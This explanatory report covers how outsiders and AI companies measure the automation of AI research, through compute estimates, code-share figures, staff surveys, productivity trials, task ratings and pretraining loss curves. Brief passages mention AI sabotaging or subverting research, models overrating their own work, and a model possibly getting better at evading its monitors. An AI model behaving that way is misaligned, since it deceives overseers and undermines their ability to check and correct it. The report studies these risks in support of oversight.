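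The images don't show which chips are in the racks, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei fills a new building with the chips it was selling four months earlier. This gave an estimate of about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. To compare different chips, Epoch converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed. A 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H100, and the total came to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

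A less visible assumption in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* is that only about 76% of the racks in each building are in use, the rate reported for the surrounding district. If Huawei has filled every rack in the three running buildings, the estimate should be about 107,000. To check whether their estimate was too high, Cottier and Bye compared it with Huawei's sales. It implied that Horinger had taken about 11% of all the 910C chips sold, which they considered plausible.

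The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Horinger has about 7% as much compute, with a confidence interval of 3% to 13%, so it is far smaller despite the large error. Comparing the two sites by electrical power would have been much more misleading, because Huawei's chips do less computing per watt. Horinger uses an estimated 170 MW, which is 18% of Colossus 2's 946 MW.

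Outside estimates can also test what companies say about themselves. Tom's Hardware reported that satellite images of Colossus 2 showed only 350 MW of cooling, despite claims that the site had reached 1 GW. By June 2026 the sources agreed more closely. A company filing implied at least 830 MW of server power, and Epoch AI calculated about 850 MW from the cooling equipment and 900 MW from the gas turbines. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* proposes using such images to help verify future international agreements on AI. The images could reveal a large secret building project, but a data centre used to train a new model looks much the same from above as one used to answer customers' questions.

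Epoch's database is also incomplete. Epoch estimates that it includes 46% of the world's AI compute, with an interval of 30% to 79%. The smaller sites it leaves out add up, and Amazon's standard buildings are easy to miss because they have no obvious fans outside, even though one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

### Who uses the chips

A data centre's owner and its users are often different companies. SpaceX owns the chips at Colossus 2, but Anthropic and the coding company Cursor use some of them, and the terms of such deals are often secret. To get from sites to companies, Epoch also estimates how many AI chips each manufacturer has sold, using financial reports and company disclosures, then who bought them and who rents them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the results for five developers at the end of 2025:

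| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

DeepMind's interval is wide because Google also needs chips for its other products and cloud customers, and doesn't publish how it divides them. OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its total capacity over time, in electrical power: about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch calculates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in those two years. Its electrical power grew less than tenfold, and newer chips account for the rest.

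Counting chips can mislead for the same reason. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of the chips it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their total computing power doubled. Even H100-equivalents measure only peak arithmetic speed. Running AI agents also depends on memory and the links between chips. By a measure that includes these, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity alone grew 2.6-fold. The faster figure is probably more relevant to concerns about large numbers of automated researchers.

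### How OpenAI divided its compute spending

Satellite images can't show how a company splits its compute between research and customers. Epoch estimated the split for OpenAI in 2024 from figures the company had given investors, which The Information and the New York Times obtained. OpenAI put its costs at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models, mostly for customers) and $1 billion for research compute. The research compute figure was only one year's share of a cost that OpenAI spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, doubled the figure to $2 billion, and added the training costs to get $5 billion for research and development.

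R&D therefore took about 74% of the $6.8 billion total. The guess about accounting matters little, since spreading the cost over three years would raise that share only to 77%. The documents are a larger concern because they date from September 2024, so the last quarter is a forecast, and they presumably leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch found that by 2025 OpenAI's compute was split roughly evenly between R&D and inference.

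Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went on the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, which helps show whether OpenAI was unusual. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those figures with the estimated cost of the companies' released models. Final runs took 9.6% of the money at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% if one family of video models is excluded.

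These are shares of spending, not of computing work. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because jobs fail or sit idle while someone fixes a bug, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the dollars. They would still be a small part of the total, so training compute is a poor guide to research effort. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. Over the same period, OpenAI's R&D compute spending was rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

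The public figures are too coarse to track automation. If OpenAI's researchers hand more of their work to AI agents, the company will use more compute to run those agents, but none of the published categories separates that use from other research or from serving customers. Companies can separate it using their own records. Epoch AI also could not separate staff costs from other spending for Anthropic, though it could for MiniMax and Z.ai, so nobody outside Anthropic could calculate its capital share from that data.

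### Counting researchers

Outsiders estimate staff numbers from professional profiles, job advertisements and press reports. They want to count the people doing AI research, and Chan and colleagues would leave out sales, legal and marketing staff and anyone who builds products on top of finished models. Public profiles rarely allow such a count, because several companies give researchers and software engineers the same title, "member of technical staff", and people can be slow to update their profiles when they move. A job advertisement shows that a company wants to hire, but it may cover several jobs, and the company may never fill any of them.

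Even OpenAI's total number of employees is uncertain. Press reports and market research firms gave similar figures until the end of 2023, but since then the press figures have been about half those of the market research firms. The two sources therefore also disagree about how fast the company has grown. The market research firms don't publish their methods.

Even a reliable staff count would be hard to interpret. AI might let a company do the same research with fewer people, but Chan and colleagues expect human work to become more valuable before full automation, because people will still have to do whatever AI can't. A company could automate most of its research and keep hiring people to do the rest. Funding and changes of strategy also affect headcount, so a rise or fall alone would be weak evidence about how much research a company has automated.

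### Less compute for the same result

Compute efficiency improves when a model can reach the same performance with less compute. If a given benchmark score takes half as much training compute this year as last year, efficiency has doubled. Better algorithms and better data both improve efficiency, so a large and sustained acceleration in efficiency is one thing we would expect to see if AI were speeding up research.

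To estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given score is falling, researchers gather models with known training compute, plot their scores against that compute, and read off how much was needed to reach a fixed score in each year. Suppose last year's models needed 10²⁵ FLOP to score 60% and this year's need 4 × 10²⁴, a 2.5-fold gain. If each compute figure is uncertain by a factor of three, their ratio is uncertain by a factor of nearly five, and there may have been no gain at all. Using many models over several years reduces the error but makes recent changes harder to detect. Companies know their own compute and can train small models for the comparison, though this takes compute away from other work.

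Efficiency also does not measure the best performance anyone can reach. Chan and colleagues give the example of a benchmark on which scoring 50% takes fewer resources every year while the top score stays at 75%.

A more serious difficulty is that the same invention can improve efficiency more at a larger scale. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Gundlach and others of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM, which reads text one step at a time. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The only change between the two measurements was a 30-fold increase in compute.

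Both of those runs are tiny, and the 50,000-chip example above is about five billion times the size of the larger one, so the figures can't simply be extended to current models. But they suggest that a company that keeps building bigger data centres could measure faster efficiency gains without producing new ideas any faster. An observer might then credit automated research with an improvement that came from buying chips. Measuring the gain at several fixed amounts of compute would help to separate the effect of new ideas from the effect of more compute.

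### The AI Index and the loss of disclosure

Many readers find these figures in the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. The 2026 edition, like earlier ones, is mainly a compilation of benchmark results, data on published papers and private investment, job advertisements, professional profiles and surveys, most of it collected by other organisations. It is convenient for comparing long trends. It is less useful as an independent check, because it draws on Epoch AI's research, and a training compute figure that appears in both may be the same estimate.

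The Index can't include what its sources don't cover, such as unreleased models or how researchers divide their time between their own work and checking AI's. It is also published only once a year, and at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow about tenfold between editions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) warns that if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s, yearly assessments will come too late to inform decisions, and recommends following several indicators in real time.

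Public records have become less useful, especially for individual models, since many companies stopped disclosing training compute in 2024. Without the number of parameters and tokens, analysts can't use the 6*ND* rule and have to estimate compute by guessing which chips were used and for how long. When there isn't enough evidence for that either, Epoch estimates compute from benchmark scores. It fits curves relating compute to scores for models whose compute is known, then finds the compute that would normally produce the undisclosed model's scores.

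Inferring a model's compute from its benchmark scores is reasonable for a rough ranking, but it is circular as a measure of efficiency. If a company found a way to reach the same scores with a tenth of the compute, this method would overestimate its compute about tenfold and the efficiency gain would not show up. Epoch therefore tells researchers to exclude these estimates when they study how performance depends on compute. The models most likely to be excluded are the newest ones with the least public information, where an acceleration would show first.

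Information about whole companies has held up better, thanks to stock market listings and OpenAI's disclosures about power. In November 2026, Epoch AI was able to report that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and that its compute spending was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. With inputs growing that quickly, some acceleration in capabilities would not be surprising even if AI did none of the research. Sarma and colleagues expect estimates of AI's share of the research to be far less reliable when inferred from outside signals than when companies monitor it themselves.

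## Measuring AI's share of research work inside companies

In 2026 Anthropic published several figures on automation from its own records and staff surveys, and OpenAI and Google published a few. Anthropic reported that code per engineer had risen more than 45-fold, but in August it judged that its research had not yet doubled in speed. Someone who saw only one of these figures could get a very different impression of how far automation has gone, depending on which one it was.

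### Code written by AI

One widely quoted indicator is the share of new code that AI wrote. To calculate it, a company needs software that labels code by author as it enters the codebase, and a rule for counting AI-written lines that a person has edited.

In May 2026, Anthropic's records attributed to Claude more than 80% of the lines of code that engineers merged into its production codebase (the code its systems run), according to *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic considers the May figure conservative because its records have gaps and ordinary programs, not people, generated some of the remaining lines. The company's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, but they were also counting scripts and experimental code. By September, Claude was writing over 90%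 of code contributions, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

Google's figure is 50% of new code, which Chan and colleagues take from an early 2026 call with investors. This doesn't necessarily mean Google was behind, because the figure is some months older and presumably includes code for search, maps and other products that have little to do with AI research. The share also depends on what a company counts as AI-written. Counting every accepted autocomplete suggestion gives a higher share than counting only the work of agents.

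A rising share means people type less of the code, but the research may not finish much sooner. Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, argued in October 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, far short of the tenfold gain one might naively infer from that share. AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value, which raises the share much more than it raises useful output. Staff at a company that sells a coding tool also have reasons to use it as much as possible, to learn what it can do and to test it.

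Code per engineer has the same weakness. At Anthropic, lines of code merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. The figure began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The filing that Infobae described put daily code per engineer in the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 level.

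The two indicators are hard to reconcile. If Claude wrote at least 80% of an eightfold total, all the other code came to at most 1.6 times the 2024 level per engineer. If Claude wrote 90% of a 45-fold total, the other code came to 4.5 times the 2024 level. Engineers who had mostly stopped typing code are unlikely to have nearly tripled their handwritten output in a few months. More likely, Claude's true share was well above 90%, or automatic generators and gaps in the records account for much of the rest. A change in what Anthropic counted may also explain part of the jump from eight to 45. The June figure describes the typical engineer, whereas a few people running large numbers of agents could raise a company-wide average.

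Code output has grown much faster than the research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but the company did not yet believe AI had doubled its speed. One reason is that people still have to check the code, and Anthropic found that human review had become a new bottleneck. Another is that some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, but no company would have paid for that, so the fixes were useful without saving Anthropic four years of labour.

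On 6 September OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that completes well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that the accompanying figure of 3.1 workdays reflects how much work OpenAI hands to its agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People still decide what needs doing, and several agents then work on limited parts of it in parallel. A day of delegated work saves less than a day of a researcher's time if somebody has to specify the task and check the result, and it saves no time if the result is wrong.

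### Asking the staff

Surveys can cover the parts of research that produce no code. Chan and colleagues suggest asking researchers how much faster AI makes them at each kind of task, how many hours a week it saves, and whether it could replace a newly hired junior colleague. If pretraining staff report a larger gain than safety staff, that is some evidence that AI is speeding up capabilities research more than safety research. But answers can change even when the tools stay the same, because people may overrate a tool while it is new and underrate it once they are used to it. Researchers may also leave out tasks that AI has taken over completely, because they no longer think of them as part of their job.

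Companies already use surveys for serious decisions. In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could easily do the work of its entry-level researchers. The model had saturated most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. One of the 16 had not directly answered the central question, and METR expected Anthropic to correct its report to make that clear.

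Anthropic has also run larger surveys. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 people at length and compared the answers with data on their use of Claude Code (Anthropic 2025). In March 2026 it polled 130 employees from its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, counting only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude jobs like the 800 fixes. Anthropic found the overall picture plausible but expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question's subtleties.

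The fourfold figure had first appeared in Mythos Preview's system card, the document that Anthropic publishes about a new model, with few details of the survey. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that "four times as productive" could mean several very different things:

- Anthropic would do equally well if it gave up AI and all its staff worked four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking.
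- It would do equally well if it gave up AI and had four times as many staff. This is a weaker claim, because extra people are less useful than faster ones.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This is weaker again, because people choose their work partly according to what AI makes easy.

For example, suppose an engineer spends half of a 40-hour week on coding and half on meetings, planning and reading. If AI makes the coding four times as fast and doesn't change the time spent on the rest, the same work takes 25 hours instead of 40, so the engineer is 1.6 times as fast overall. But if asked about AI's effect on productivity, the engineer might honestly answer "four". Redwood's low-confidence guess for the first meaning was about 1.55.

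Redwood also estimates how much faster AI would improve if staff worked faster. In simplified notation, its formula is

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{2}{3} \times S^{0.55} \times K^{0.45} + \frac{1}{3}$$

*S* is how many times faster the staff work, and *K* is the growth in compute for experiments. The exponents reflect that faster researchers are less useful if they have to wait for experiments. The two-thirds is the share of AI progress that Redwood attributes to better algorithms. The remaining third comes from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. With no extra compute, AI progress is about 1.75 times as fast when *S* is 4, and 1.18 times as fast when *S* is 1.55.

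The exponents are educated guesses. Redwood finds 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, but also 0.3 and 0.7. The first pair turns a fourfold gain into a speed-up of about 2.1 times, and the second into about 1.3 times. Anthropic stated in its system card that AI would have to help staff roughly ten times as much as it did for overall progress to double. Taken literally, that means a 40-fold gain. Redwood thinks about fivefold would be enough, and cites a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that implies about eightfold.

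This disagreement matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at twofold progress. If staff were four times as fast, Redwood's formula would put the company close to the threshold, while Anthropic's estimate would leave it far from it. Redwood allows that Anthropic may have meant only that its survey answers don't measure productivity in any precise sense. In that case, the fourfold figure was a poor basis for judging how close the company was to any threshold.

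Redwood asks companies to publish the exact survey question and how long people spent answering it, and would like a third party to run the same survey at several companies. It also prefers responses from employees who understand the different definitions and follow AI forecasting to those from a random sample, because they would be easier to interpret. But these employees may also share forecasters' expectations, so results from both groups would be worth reporting.

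### METR's productivity trials

People can be wrong about whether AI speeds up their work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR's Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked for years on the open-source projects in the study. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks had taken 19% longer with AI.

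The slowdown itself is out of date, since the programmers used early 2025 models. They also worked on code they knew extremely well, which left the AI little to contribute. The gap between their estimated and measured speed is more relevant. They believed AI had cut the time they needed by 20%, which would have made them 1.25 times as fast. They were actually 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing Anthropic's fourfold median by the same factor gives about 2.7. There is no particular reason to expect the same error from other people using much better tools, but an error of the size METR observed would make a large difference to Anthropic's figure.

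In August 2025, METR began trying to repeat the experiment with newer tools. In *We are changing our developer productivity experiment design* (2026), Becker, Rush and colleagues estimated that programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and that new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered the results unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The experiment therefore probably missed the tasks on which AI would have helped most, and the true saving was probably larger. Measuring the time spent on each task had also become difficult, because some programmers ran several agents at once and switched between them.

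The first trial is evidence that self-reports overstate the gain, and the second is evidence that an experiment can understate it. A company could avoid some of METR's recruitment problems by assigning its own staff, but this would deliberately slow part of its research. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing people working alone, AI working alone and mixed teams on the same research tasks. If mixed teams do better than AI alone, people still add something. If AI alone does as well, a company has less reason to keep people involved. The results would be hard to compare from year to year because the people would differ.

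### Time, teams and permissions

Time records don't depend on researchers' estimates of their own speed. Chan and colleagues propose software that uses AI to classify what is on each researcher's screen. It would separate research done by hand, such as writing code or designing an experiment, from instructing AI and reviewing its output. The company would publish the average share of time spent on each activity. A steady shift from work done by hand to instructing and reviewing AI would be strong evidence of automation in practice.

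Priorities can also change how people spend their time. In the month before a product launch, researchers might do more testing and less design, regardless of what AI can do. Screen records also miss the time someone spends thinking about a problem on the way home, and can't distinguish an easy hour from one spent concentrating hard on an agent's mistakes. Employees may worry that their employer will use the same records to judge them, so a company would need to decide who can see individual data before it collects any.

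Headcount is informative only when broken down by team and seniority. If a pretraining team shrinks by ten people while a safety team grows by ten, the total stays the same, but the company has changed considerably. If AI lets a smaller team produce as much as before, fewer people are also available to check what AI does. Even with a breakdown, headcount can still mislead because it also changes with funding and strategy, as it does in outside estimates.

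Chan and colleagues would also measure the spread of performance within each team, because a widening gap might mean that some researchers get much more out of AI than others. They suggest salaries, compute budgets, completed goals or the number of code changes as rough measures of performance. The number of code changes now looks like the worst of these, since agents can easily inflate it. None of them works very well for research, because an important result can come after a long unproductive period.

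Permission lists record what AI may do without a person's approval. For each action, such as changing production code, starting a training run or releasing a model, the company lists how much human review is required and any exceptions. If an agent needed a manager's approval to start a large training run in January and no longer needs it in June, the company has handed the agent a significant decision. That may be justified if the agent makes fewer mistakes than people do.

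A list of rules may not show what people do. A reviewer who approves every request within seconds still satisfies a rule that requires human approval. Chan and colleagues therefore also suggest surveying the people involved in each high-stakes decision about whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation they adopted with little change. Researchers may understate AI's part to protect their reputations. AI could also play a large part in decisions without speeding up the work, if those decisions are bad.

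The indicators most directly about oversight are whether a company's safeguards would catch AI sabotaging its research, how prone the models are to misbehave, how many defects AI-generated work contains, and how often AI has subverted real research.

### Compute allocation and capital share

Chan and colleagues divide a company's compute into experiments, several stages of training, evaluation, internal inference (running models for the company's own work) and deployment to customers. They suggest that software could label each job by purpose when it reaches the company's machines.

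If internal inference and customer use both triple, the company has probably just grown. If internal inference triples while customer use rises by a fifth, staff are relying on AI much more heavily, or at least using more compute for it. The comparison can mislead, though, because a new model that needs half as much compute for each task would halve internal inference even if the agents did as much work as before. Pressure from investors might also push compute towards paying customers. Companies may also classify the same job differently. When a model writes practice problems for training its successor, one company could count the compute as internal inference and another as training.

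Anthropic included compute allocation in its September figures partly because, according to Wheatley, compute is one of the easiest inputs to AI research to verify, so it could be useful in a future agreement to slow down. Anthropic expects all three of its September measurements to change if companies coordinate on pace. It plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor them.

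Capital share needs only two totals from the accounts:

$$\text{capital share} = \frac{\text{compute costs for R\&D}}{\text{total R\&D spending}} \times 100$$

A company that spends $6 billion on compute out of $8 billion on research has a capital share of 75%. The other $2 billion pays for staff and everything else. The share should rise as AI takes over work from people, but other changes can have the same effect, or hide it, as some invented cases show:

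| Change | Compute | Other costs | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6.0bn | $2.0bn | 75% |
| A bigger training run costs an extra $2bn | $8.0bn | $2.0bn | 80% |
| Agents costing $0.1bn replace staff costing $0.5bn | $6.1bn | $1.5bn | 80% |
| The price of compute falls by a third | $4.0bn | $2.0bn | 67% |

The bigger training run raises the share to 80% without any new automation. Replacing a quarter of the other costs with agents also raises it to 80%. A breakdown of compute would show which had happened, because the increase would come from training in the first case and from internal inference in the second. Total spending would also help, since it rises by $2 billion in the first case and falls by $0.4 billion in the second.

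Capital share is still worth collecting because it takes almost no extra work. Companies already track research spending for budgets and tax, and standard tax definitions of research would make their figures easier to compare. Capital share is also less sensitive to disclose than the full breakdown of compute, though readers would need that breakdown to interpret a change.

### Rating who leads the work

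In its September figures, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic distinguishes work that AI leads from work on which AI collaborates with people. Wheatley gives choosing the direction of research as an example of a consequential decision that could pass to AI as it leads more of the work.

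This is closer than lines of code to what people want to know, but the ratings came from Anthropic's own models. If those models overrate their own work, as models did in Epoch AI's test, they might credit Claude with leading a project when a researcher had made the important choices. A company could check for this by having people rate a sample of the same projects without seeing the model's answers. It would also have to use the same model to rate projects every month, because a newer model that gives Claude more credit would raise the figure even if Claude's role hadn't changed.

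The growth may also look more abrupt than it was. If AI's part in most projects grew gradually over the spring, and many projects moved from just below the threshold for "leads" to just above it during the summer, the share of work that AI leads would rise sharply even though no single project had changed suddenly. Publishing the share of work at every level of AI involvement would show whether this had happened.

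An earlier Anthropic experiment shows how much the choice of cases can affect such ratings. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had gone off course, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the person's step or the model's was better. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's step 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Anthropic then ran the test on 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, and the judge preferred the models' steps only about 20% of the time. It is reassuring that the judge didn't always favour the models, but this result also means that the 64% isn't a general comparison between Claude and Anthropic's researchers, and Anthropic doesn't present it as one. The rise from 51% to 64% is more meaningful,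 because both models were tested on the same 129 moments.

### A shared list of tasks

Even an accurate 26% would be hard to compare with another company's figure, because companies divide research into tasks in different ways. Economists who study automation have a standard list of tasks in O\*NET, a US database that covers about 1,000 jobs. But the first task in its closest entry to AI researcher is analysing problems to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which is so vague that it could cover most of what an AI company does.

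Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) proposes a more detailed list, which divides the work of a frontier AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks. The category for running things, for example, consists of monitoring training and test runs, keeping large clusters of computers healthy, and keeping the service for customers reliable. Epoch split a task in two whenever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. It gave extra detail to tasks that call for research judgement, such as deciding whether to scale up a new training method, because people disagree most about those.

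Epoch's staff then rated how far current AI automates each task:

| Rating | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Occasionally convenient, without changing how people work |
| 2 | Assists: speeds up parts, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close direction |
| 4 | Leads: completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises and approves |
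| 5 | Autonomous: does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Levels 3 and 4 use the same words as Anthropic's September measurement. If several companies rated the same sixty tasks on this scale, a reader could see whether AI leads experiment design at one company and only assists at another. The list would also show which tasks other indicators cover. Google's 50%, for instance, concerns only the tasks that produce code. Companies could use the list to organise staff surveys, or to sort their AI agents' logs by kind of work.

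Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective, and companies could apply them differently. One company might rate a task 4 because the agent finishes it alone, while another might rate the same task 3 because a person always rewrites the conclusion. To rate tasks consistently, companies would need worked examples and ideally an outside rater who had seen logs from more than one company.

Counting tasks would also be the wrong way to turn the ratings into a percentage, because it ignores how much time each task takes. Suppose AI leads 45 of 60 tasks, but people used to spend half their time on the other 15. Counting tasks gives 75%, and weighting them by time gives 50%. Splitting one of the AI-led tasks into three would raise the first figure without changing the second. Records of how researchers spent their time before automation could supply the weights, though they would become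 outdated as the work changed.

Some tasks may disappear without AI learning to do them. For example, researchers write memos to tell colleagues what they have found, but AI agents might share results differently. Epoch concedes that future AI could make progress in ways very unlike human research, in which case a list of what people do now would miss the important work until someone updated it.

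## Publishing pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its first training stage. It applies whether people or AI built the model, and it doesn't depend on a list of research tasks. Companies almost never shared this number until late 2026, when the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic both published their companies' figures and disagreed about whether the industry should base limits on them.

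### From probabilities to perplexity

A language model reads text as tokens and, at each point, gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model "I really like", looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate", and takes minus the natural logarithm of that number. The tester does the same for every token in a test text and averages the results:

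$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

*N* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 10%, that token contributes 2.30 to the sum. A probability of 50% contributes 0.69, and a probability of 100% contributes 0.

Perplexity is *e* to the power of the loss. When loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9, perplexity falls from 7.39 to 6.69. A perplexity of 7.39 means the model's predictions are, on average, about as uncertain as a choice between seven equally likely tokens. Charts labelled "log-perplexity" show the loss itself.

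Small changes in loss can matter a great deal, because most tokens are easy to predict. Suppose a model already predicts 990 of every 1,000 tokens almost perfectly, and the other ten require some understanding of the text. If the probability it gives the correct token in each of those ten cases rises from 5% to 50%, the average loss falls by only 0.023.

Companies can't directly compare their losses, partly because they use different tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens. A word that is one token for one model may be three for another, and the second and third are easy to guess from the first. Cutting text more finely therefore lowers the average loss per token without making the model better. Davidmanheim (2026) writes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing losses directly would make Anthropic's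 models look much closer to any fixed limit.

Counting bits per byte removes most of this problem. A byte is a unit of stored text, roughly one English letter, and a passage has the same number of bytes whichever tokeniser a company uses:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L \times \text{number of tokens}}{\ln 2 \times \text{number of bytes}}$$

In an invented example, one model splits a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens and has a loss of 0.90 nats per token, while another splits it into 350 tokens and has a loss of 0.65. The second model's loss is much lower per token but slightly higher per byte, at 0.328 bits compared with 0.325 for the first.

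The two models still have to be tested on the same text. Code, with its brackets and repeated names, is much more predictable than a novel, and changing the units does not correct for that.

### OpenAI's curve and the proposed limits

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki argues that AI's intelligence comes mainly from training ever better predictors of data, and that most other methods only make use of that intelligence.

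In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) report that OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed set of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. They fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The second line covers less than a year, so the ratio is uncertain. In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 gives METR's range for the speedup as roughly 4 to 10 times, and adds that capability scores did not speed up nearly as much.

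Before 2026 the curve was nearly flat. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses despite being almost three years apart. Part of the flatness may be an artefact, because OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokeniser made fewer and longer tokens, each would be harder to predict, which would hide some progress. The tokeniser change can't explain the steep fall in 2026, but the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact too. thezvi doubts Ord's suggestion, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

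Pachocki proposed that companies agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Each would commit not to cross a limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once loss on OpenAI's test reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be.

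OpenAI's best unreleased model was already close to that range in November, at 0.732. At the 2026 rate, a successor would reach 0.7 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the earlier rate, reaching 0.7 would have taken about a year and a half. Companies that wanted a limit in that range would have very little time to agree on a test text and a milestone. OpenAI staff said they had not yet made a specific proposal.

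Loss also gives only a vague warning of what a model will be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A company could know that its next model will predict code better without knowing whether it will be better at, say, evading its monitors.

### Anthropic's curve and the missing training stage

On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published the company's own curve. Kaplan called loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pachocki had listed other advantages: loss covers a wide range of abilities in a single number, doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and is available to a company before the later training stages begin.

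Anthropic's curve also steepens in 2026. Its loss stayed at 0.279 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. It fell to 0.250 by April 2026 and to 0.225 in November, with an unreleased model that is the strongest Anthropic uses internally. These numbers are far below OpenAI's, but Kaplan warns that only the shapes of the curves can be compared, because each company uses its own data and units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Both companies' losses have fallen by about 19% since mid-2024, but even that match may mean little, because every text has some unpredictability that no model can remove, and the amount differs between texts.

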